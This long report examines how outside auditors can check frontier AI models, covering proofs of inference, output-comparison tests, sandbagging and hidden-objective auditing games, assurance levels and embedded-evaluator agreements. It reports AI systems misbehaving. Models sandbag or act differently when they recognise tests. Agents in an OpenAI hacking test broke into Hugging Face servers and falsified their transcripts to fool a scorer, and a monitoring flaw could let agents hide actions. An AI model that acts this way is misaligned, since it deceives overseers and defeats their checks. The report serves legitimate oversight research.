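*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the developer reveal one path through the calculation. On a seven-billion-parameter model, this took milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. However, the auditor sees the weights along that path, so repeated checks would expose more of the model.

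Zero-knowledge proofs keep the developer's weights secret, but the developer sees the auditor's questions because it has to run the model on them. The proofs suit an auditor who distrusts every hardware manufacturer and whose questions don't need to stay secret. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends them for occasional audits but prefers sampled checks for heavy traffic.

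### Comparing outputs

Enclaves and proofs both require the developer's cooperation. Without it, an outsider can still compare the text that two services produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a model they trust and from the service they are checking. They then count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the distance between the two services is

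D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

where P is the trusted model, Q is the service, and S is the average number of matching positions between two answers to the same prompt.

Suppose two answers from the trusted model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from the service also match at 12, but an answer from the trusted model and one from the service match at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If the service were running the trusted model, D would be close to zero. To check whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times and recalculates D each time.

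Gao and colleagues' test typically caught altered models, including compressed and watermarked ones, 77 percent of the time, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Its false-alarm rate was 5 percent. They used it to audit 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. This does not prove bad intent, since a company may compress a model to save money without thinking of it as a different product. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. He disclosed this, and the company did not see the results before publication.

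Cai and colleagues examined how well this test works against a company trying to evade it. When only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it usually missed the compression even when every answer came from the compressed version, a much weaker result than Gao and colleagues reported. Checking whether the answers match exactly doesn't work either, because different companies' computers can produce different text from the same model, even with settings meant to remove randomness.

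The probabilities a model assigns to each token are a stronger signal, because even a small alteration to the model changes them noticeably. But the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison, and a company can stop providing the probabilities.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to companies that resell access to models such as GPT-5, and found differences from the official services. It warns that passing the test does not prove that the reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a method that also estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to another model.

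An auditor of a closed model has no trusted copy of it, but could save the prompts and answers from the audit and run the same prompts on the public product after launch. Differences in the answers might reveal even light retraining, which Gao and colleagues' test detected more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A new filter or new standing instructions could also produce a positive result, so the auditor would have to ask the developer what had changed. The developer could evade the test by recognising the saved prompts and sending them to the old model.

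### What a valid proof leaves open

Volkswagen's cars would have passed a fingerprint check, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. A language model could also behave differently in a test if it has *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Its weights would be the same in the test and in the product, and every signature would be valid.

An auditor also can't tell from a commitment how the developer arrived at the weights. The developer may have trained the model on questions similar to those in the test, or picked whichever of 27 versions happened to score highest. A proof of training could expose some of this, but nobody has shown that such proofs are practical for the largest language models.

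A signature also can't show that the evaluator brought out the model's full ability. Astra's score on the same puzzle games depended heavily on the settings, and an enclave could have attested to any of the results. Enclaves can also make weak elicitation harder to notice. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave releases only one overall score, so the auditor can't read the answers and discover that a badly written prompt made the model fail. AVERI's staff received the answers in the Google pilot, which is better for tests of dangerous abilities.

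The product around the model can change as well. The table shows which changes would alter a fingerprint that covers only the weights.

| Difference between the test and the product | Different fingerprint? |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Yes |
| The developer compresses the model | Yes, even if it behaves almost the same |
| The product has other standing instructions, tools or filters | No |
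| The product allows more computing for each answer | No |
| The model behaves differently because it recognises a test | No |

A broader commitment can cover the third and fourth rows. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the standing instructions. But every small change then requires a new approval, so a developer that adjusts its filters each week would have to repeat part of the audit each time or persuade the auditor that the change did not matter.

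Even a broad commitment protects only the people who check it. A customer can verify that each reply came from the audited model, but this check would not reveal whether the developer's own staff are using a more capable version without filters.

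## How much does deeper access help an auditor?

Researchers have tested this by planting known faults in language models and asking auditors to find them. Auditors who could retrain a model or read its training data found faults that auditors had missed when they could only question the model. Looking inside the model helped less, partly because auditors did not know how much to trust what they saw.

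### When a model performs differently under test

*Sandbagging* means performing below true ability on an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways it could arise. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail tests for dangerous abilities. An honest developer could cause sandbagging by accident if it tried to delete dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppressed it. A future model might also underperform for reasons of its own.

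Evaluation awareness makes sandbagging easier, because a model that recognises a test can underperform on it and work normally elsewhere. It can also make a model's conduct look better than it is. A model that suspects a test might admit a mistake in its code but hide the same mistake from a customer. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which leading models behaved differently during tests and imitated weaker models. They doubt that current models could get past basic monitoring, but note growing concern that such monitoring is fragile.

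It is hard to count how often a model recognises a test. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on coding work. They used Petri, a program in which one AI model invents situations to test another and other models grade the result. Most of the ratings for evaluation awareness were at the bottom of the scale. This is mildly reassuring, but a grader can count only suspicions that appear in the transcript.

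A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model is weak or that it is holding back, and an ordinary audit never reveals which. When researchers plant a fault themselves, they know the answer and can count the auditors' misses and false alarms.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three had odd habits or unexpected weaknesses that might arouse suspicion. The auditing team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

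The auditors had the models' weights from the start. In the first phase, they spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal calculations, but they could not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on a few correct solutions. The table shows their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

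| Model | Truth | Confidence before training the models | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Under the rules, the auditors caught a sandbagging model only if they were at least 90 percent confident that it was sandbagging, and cleared a harmless one only if that confidence was 50 percent or lower. By this standard, they judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The thresholds probably led the auditors to exaggerate their confidence, but that doesn't explain why Cedar was the only model they were confident about deploying after the first phase.

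The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's wrong answers, which looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model, but they found many suspicious signs in the harmless models. An AI assistant that read Baobab's answers treated its score of 49.9 percent as a sign of sandbagging because the score was so close to half. Yew was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger. The auditors had the original for comparison, but they expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and took its failures for sandbagging.

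Access to the weights gave the auditors one good clue. They trained *probes*, simple detectors that use the numbers a model calculates while it answers, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, but they also flagged Baobab and Oak whenever those models used double negatives, a harmless habit. The auditors couldn't separate the real warnings from the false ones, so they mostly relied on prompts, which misled them.

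Training the models worked better. The auditors took one correct solution to a test problem, trained the model on it repeatedly and checked whether its score on the whole test went up. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on the hacking tasks. Later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. But harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science exam, so the auditors remained suspicious of it.

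Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even if nobody has detected any. This is often enough for a test of dangerous abilities, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a network needs the model's best score and can determine blame later.

To use this method, an evaluator needs permission to train the model and a correct solution for each kind of test. Taylor and colleagues took their solutions from a stronger model, but an evaluator of the world's strongest model would have to find experts to write them. Training on one kind of test did little to expose sandbagging confined to another, so the evaluator has to cover every ability that matters. The planted sandbagging may also have been easier to remove than sandbagging that develops by itself.

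One team of auditors and a handful of models are too few to establish how often such audits fail. In an easier practice round with five other models, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. The main game was closer to an audit of a developer trying hard to deceive. It was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the auditors weren't allowed to compare the five models with each other or work out which public models they came from. A real evaluator could compare a new model with its predecessors.

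### Searching for a hidden aim

A model may also have an aim that its developer doesn't know about or doesn't disclose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden tendency towards *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The team that failed was the only one without the weights and the training data. This is consistent with access helping, but with only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference.

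Human teams cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, instead used an AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any were right.

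| What the AI auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal calculations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Reports from Petri's standard tests | 30.9% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

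The best three tools all worked through the model's inputs and outputs, and none of the tools for looking inside it did as well. An auditor may therefore not need to look inside the model, but would still need the developer to provide more access than customers usually get, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let a user write the start of the model's reply or switch off the chat format, as these tools require.

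When the AI auditor had the same three techniques available but no helper, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have made the model continue plain text, it never did.

Some tools made the auditor worse. After reading Petri's reports, it asked the model only about a third as many questions and often pursued whatever the reports had raised. The honesty tool produced confessions to faults the models did not have. Receiving 10,000 pages of documents a week before the deadline could similarly distract a human auditor.

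Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group and 22.2 percent with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden aim would resemble.

We also can't learn much about false alarms from these rates, because every model had something to find. An auditor that always makes ten guesses would make ten wrong ones about a harmless model. In the British game, false alarms were most of the problem.

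### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested auditors with different amounts of advance knowledge. Their models secretly favoured one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Some auditors knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, some knew that it might have a secret loyalty, and some also knew the circumstances that triggered the loyalty.

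These auditors used five techniques on four models and collected 1,800 answers, but never found the loyalty. Auditors who knew the politician's name did slightly better, but their most successful combination of model and technique worked in only 17 percent of attempts.

Lamerton and Roger then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 randomly chosen conversations from the training data and rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data were planted examples, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. A sample of that size would contain about 12 planted conversations, so Haiku rated most of them lower, but an auditor needs to find only one to start an investigation. When planted examples made up about 3 percent of the data, one of the three top-rated conversations was planted.

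These are tiny samples, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might create training data that looks innocent. Still, the experiment shows why training data are valuable: an auditor reading them can come across the trigger for the hidden behaviour by chance, instead of having to guess it while questioning the model. The auditor must also know that the files are complete, because a dishonest developer could remove the planted examples before handing them over. Cryptographic proofs of training could prevent this, but so far they have worked only on small models.

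### Extra information can change the result

Experiments by Slater and colleagues suggest that giving an auditor more information does not necessarily make its answer more accurate. The researchers gave Petri's auditing model extra material and measured how much reward hacking it provoked, on a scale from 1 to 10. They tested four pairings of an auditing model with a model under test, and ran 20 audits for nearly every combination of pairing and material.

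In some audits, the auditing model also received a real software project, which it could use to make its tests more realistic. The average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings started near the bottom of the scale and stayed there. In other audits, the auditing model received records of how the tested model had behaved on a similar benchmark. This raised the score in all four pairings, in one from 1.7 to 6.1.

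Slater and colleagues repeated the audits with only a short summary of the benchmark and got most of the same increase, so the records themselves mattered less than they had seemed to. The summary probably gave the auditing model ideas about how to provoke reward hacking. The extra material had no consistent effect on two other behaviours: carrying out harmful instructions and giving in to a user who pushed for a bad change to the code.

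An auditor could therefore give the same model a score of 2 or 6, depending on what the auditor has read. A developer that supplies the reading material can influence the score without hiding or falsifying anything. Slater and colleagues did not study developers, and a human auditor may be less easily swayed than an AI one. Even so, an audit report should list what the auditor received as well as what it was refused.

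### Four levels of assurance

Someone who reads that a model has passed an audit needs to know how thoroughly the auditor checked it. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to indicate this. At the lower levels the auditor relies on the developer's statements, and at the highest the auditor should be able to rule out serious deception. The costs in the table are their very uncertain estimates.

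| Level | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system for a few weeks or months, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, and staff interviews, over several months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
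| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same for several independent teams, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

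An AAL-1 auditor may discover that a model can write working code for a cyberattack, but could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out. An AAL-2 auditor should also notice if the developer published only its favourable results, because it can compare them with internal records. That comparison would have been useful when Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena. An auditor needs AAL-3 access to have a good chance of discovering a large training run that the company never mentioned.

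Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. To rule out secret training runs, an AAL-3 auditor would have to account for how the company uses all its computers, which is technically hard. The auditor would also need automatic warnings whenever a model changes, and someone other than the developer would have to pay for years of work. AAL-4 adds tests that destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, teams that share no tools or suppliers, and probably government involvement. They thought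 AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon.

AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for a treaty between countries that expect each other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Each government would want proof that didn't depend on trusting the other.

The scheme defines its levels by access and effort, and nobody has measured how often auditors at each level reach the right answer. Auditors' tasks at AAL-2 include using the model's internals to investigate sandbagging. The British auditors had the full weights and could train the models, which is more model access than AAL-2 requires, but they lacked the documents and interviews that an AAL-2 auditor would have. They misjudged three models out of five. A higher level may therefore give readers more confidence than the available methods justify.

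An accreditation body could test auditors by giving each firm a few models with planted faults and a few harmless ones, then publishing the firm's misses and false alarms. These models would have to be indistinguishable from the firm's ordinary work, or the firm might take more care with them.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings. If any of these change, the certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews the change. Otherwise a developer could keep advertising an audit of a system it no longer runs.

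### Checking the developer's answers

Evaluators still have to take a lot on trust. For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR gave the company a list of assurance questions about matters METR could not settle by testing the model. METR's conclusions depended partly on OpenAI's answers.

Asking the developer was better than silently assuming the answers, because readers can see which parts of the conclusion depend on the developer's word, and a leaked document or former employee could later contradict a specific written answer. But the answers still come from the audited party. The table pairs some questions an evaluator might ask in this position with materials listed by Brundage and colleagues that could test the answers.

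| Question to the developer | Evidence that could test the answer |
|---|---|
| Did any training make the model perform worse on dangerous tasks? | Training logs, samples of the training data and interviews with the staff who ran the training |
| Did the company's own tests produce higher scores than the evaluator's? | The full record of internal tests, and a repeat of some of them |
| Has the model tampered with a test or deceived its users? | Incident reports, internal messages and interviews |
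| Does the company have a more capable model that it did not submit? | Records of computing use, compared with the list of known models |
| Did managers follow the company's safety policy before the launch? | Minutes, release checklists and interviews with people who objected |

The developer can influence all of this evidence. Its staff write the logs and minutes, and managers can prepare employees for interviews, as Newsday did when it gave distributors the auditors' questions in advance. An auditor can make this harder by choosing log entries at random, interviewing people separately and comparing their accounts with documents written before anyone expected an audit. A false answer would then have to match many records kept by different people.

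Missing records are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, with rewards for people who report that a company has withheld something. They also want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

That rule gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it can make a rating less accurate. Buck, who works at Redwood, an organisation that has reviewed AI companies' safety work, gives an example in a LessWrong post. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some Google DeepMind employees then found the ratings less credible, presumably because they knew more about the company's security than the raters did. An auditor could avoid this by reporting separately what it found and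 what it was not allowed to see.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, so a careless auditor could create the danger it was hired to assess. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". It specifically wants to protect weights and training data, and expects assessors to show that they can keep information confidential before they receive it.

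The Forum describes a practice in which developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go, based on what they think will produce useful results. A developer could therefore refuse access to training data by calling it unnecessary, and the auditor might never learn what the data would have shown. Brundage and colleagues propose sending such disputes to an independent mediator.

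Developers can provide most of the useful access without handing over files. The British auditors' best method was to train the model on a correct solution, which an evaluator could do on the developer's computers. Secure hardware could keep the solution private. A developer could also let auditors search its training data in a locked room or on a monitored laptop, or show the most sensitive material to only one or two of the auditors. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements, because each needs to examine the other's secrets before it knows whether the deal will go ahead.

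Deeper access can create legal and commercial problems. Privacy law may restrict who can read the training data, and export controls may exclude foreign auditors from some material. Developers may also worry that an auditor who works for several of them could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Forbidding auditors from working for competitors would be difficult because so few are qualified.

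The risk of theft gives a developer a much stronger reason to refuse an auditor a copy of the model's weights than to withhold meeting minutes, internal test records or a list of training runs. Those documents may be embarrassing or commercially valuable, but nobody can use them to run the model.

### Producing evidence and judging it

Buck argues that audits often mix two jobs that require different skills. One is to produce facts, for example by testing whether a model can hack into a network or by trying to break into the company's computers. The other is to analyse all the available evidence and decide how dangerous the situation is. He sees little benefit in having the people who test a company's computer security work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment, and he criticises *Frontier AI Auditing*, among other works, for combining the two jobs.

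By his classification, METR has done both. Its tests of dangerous capabilities produce facts, while its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report analysed evidence that the company had supplied. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing the model independently.

Separating the jobs would make audits easier to organise. A specialist in biological weapons could run one set of tests without judging the whole company, and an analyst could examine the reasoning without access to the weights. Buck also expects the company to supply most of the relevant facts, so outsiders would need to produce only a small share.

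That is risky if the company's facts are wrong. An analyst who had seen only Cedar's test scores and answers would have found them consistent and convincing. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a safeguard should work and may not show how it performs in practice. An analyst therefore needs the power to send someone to collect new evidence. Brundage and colleagues' design allows for this, because a lead auditor hires specialists and remains responsible for the conclusion.

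Readers face a similar problem when an auditor's conclusion depends on evidence it can't publish. If an auditor reports that a model failed all 40 hacking tasks, readers only have to trust that it is reporting the result truthfully. If it reports that private evidence was reassuring, they also have to trust its judgment. Buck accepts that secrecy can persuade companies to share more with an auditor, but it also prevents others from checking the auditor's reasoning.

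An auditor that needs a company's cooperation has a reason to soften bad news, even if it works inside the company's offices and can see nearly everything. Buck calls this tension "pretty concerning". He says Redwood is mostly free of it because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them, though that would be a setback. Such an organisation can publish an unwelcome conclusion at less risk to itself, but without those relationships it would have to work mostly from what developers had chosen to make public.

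## What do current agreements and laws secure?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. The agreements OpenAI signed in November offer access to training data, unreleased models and monitoring records, which black-box testers never see. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, negotiated what they could examine and kept the right to remove evidence from the evaluators' public reports. European regulators have stronger legal powers, but these do not provide for routine audits of every leading model.

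### Anthropic's pledge and the White House accord

An *embedded evaluator* works on a developer's premises and can see some of what its staff see. Anthropic promised this access first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In mid-September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have employee-like access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the partnership as the first of its kind in the field.

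Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses, so a critical audit could damage a product Accenture helps sell. The two companies did not address this possible conflict in their press releases, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR. Accenture may well use separate teams, but both would belong to a firm that wants to keep Anthropic as a partner. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

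On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and NPR took it as a signal that the government would not regulate for now. A company that hires an evaluator for a narrow job could plausibly claim to have kept the promise. The accord therefore secures little by itself, and finding out what an evaluator is allowed to examine requires reading the individual contract.

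### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had given outside evaluators access before it made any of these promises. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, hundreds of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher then investigated the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, presents their findings and most of the terms they worked under.

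METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. Refusing a fee removes only part of the pressure on METR. According to NPR, it has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned fixes. The investigators could explain how the agents had organised the attack, but they could not judge whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or responded well.

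The auditors were due to spend two days on site. After their first report they had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and after their second they pointed out gaps. OpenAI invited them back both times, which brought the total to six days, and gave them a fuller set of records. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. This is good evidence that OpenAI cooperated, but the first set of records was incomplete, which shows why an auditor needs to be able to ask for more.

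Access to every record is much less useful if the auditor lacks the time to examine them. Three people could not read all the records in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

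Some of the records were also false. The agents in the hacking test wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had made it look in places as though they had run a different command. The changes were small, but they mean that a developer could hand over all its logs in good faith and still give the auditor false information, because the model under investigation had tampered with them.

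The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators also stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore judge roughly how much the redactions matter.

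OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators adjusted its structure, emphasis and tone. They admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Their account shows how relying on voluntary access can lead investigators to soften a report even if the company makes no threats.

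METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for a second exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, in which one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and speak to some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

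OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A company has good reason to keep the details of a security weakness private, at least until it fixes the weakness, but telling readers that something important is missing would not help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

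### OpenAI's four agreements

In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. The first agreements came on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models.

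The blogger thezvi quotes the announcement and Apollo's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table summarises the four jobs. A *reinforcement learning run* is a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with topics agreed in advance |
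| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; a second assessment, of monitoring, still has no agreed scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of its trained models are good enough | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

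Assessors can get much better material than an ordinary tester receives. Depending on the job, they can see saved versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and OpenAI's monitoring records. This type of access is close to the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, although each assessor sees only part of the material.

The agreed assessment is less extensive than the broad survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR can decide what to look for within the run it examines. But if it finds nothing wrong in the largest run, readers will learn little about OpenAI's other runs.

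None of the four jobs is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Transluce may come close to this in early 2027, when it hopes to spend about eight weeks studying, among other things, how test results affect decisions to release a model. So far, the two organisations have only stated an intention to do this.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. It will help OpenAI find and correct faults during training, which may make the models safer, but it mainly serves the company's own researchers. thezvi mentions a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion. That suggests some independence, but advice to a developer is still not an outside assessment of it.

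Apollo has published the most detailed terms. OpenAI must agree to the models, time periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. However, an embarrassing training log may also contain a real trade secret, and Apollo would struggle to prove why OpenAI had withheld it.

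Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

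Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team turned off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could check for a gap in the monitoring records it is allowed to see. If it can't see the records for that weekend, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, which would alert the company that an employee had talked. If OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could say so in its report and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the allegation. This restriction stops assessors from publishing rumours, but it also makes employees hesitate to share damaging information.

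Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer monitoring exercise. Apollo will write two reports containing its own conclusions, methods and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect their ability to judge its conclusions.

Critics compared all this with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Mother Jones complained that, in many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer.)

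OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. These are fair points about a pilot, but the agreements still fall short of what Altman promised, because an employee who could speak only to selected colleagues, about selected projects, for six weeks would have less access than most employees.

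### Three dismissals

About six weeks before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the access removed.

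OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed that the three fired researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also described a "breach of trust" without giving details, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR declined to comment.

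Outsiders cannot settle this without evidence that OpenAI has not published. The three and the company each have an interest in their own version. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a developer that invites outsiders in has to be strict about what its staff hand over. Employers also often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public.

However, the effect on audits depends only partly on who is right. If even the employee assigned to work with METR did not know which conversation he had lost his job over, his former colleagues will probably say less to the next evaluator. The approved list in the November agreements may reassure the people on it, because they know they have permission to talk, but it gives no one else that protection.

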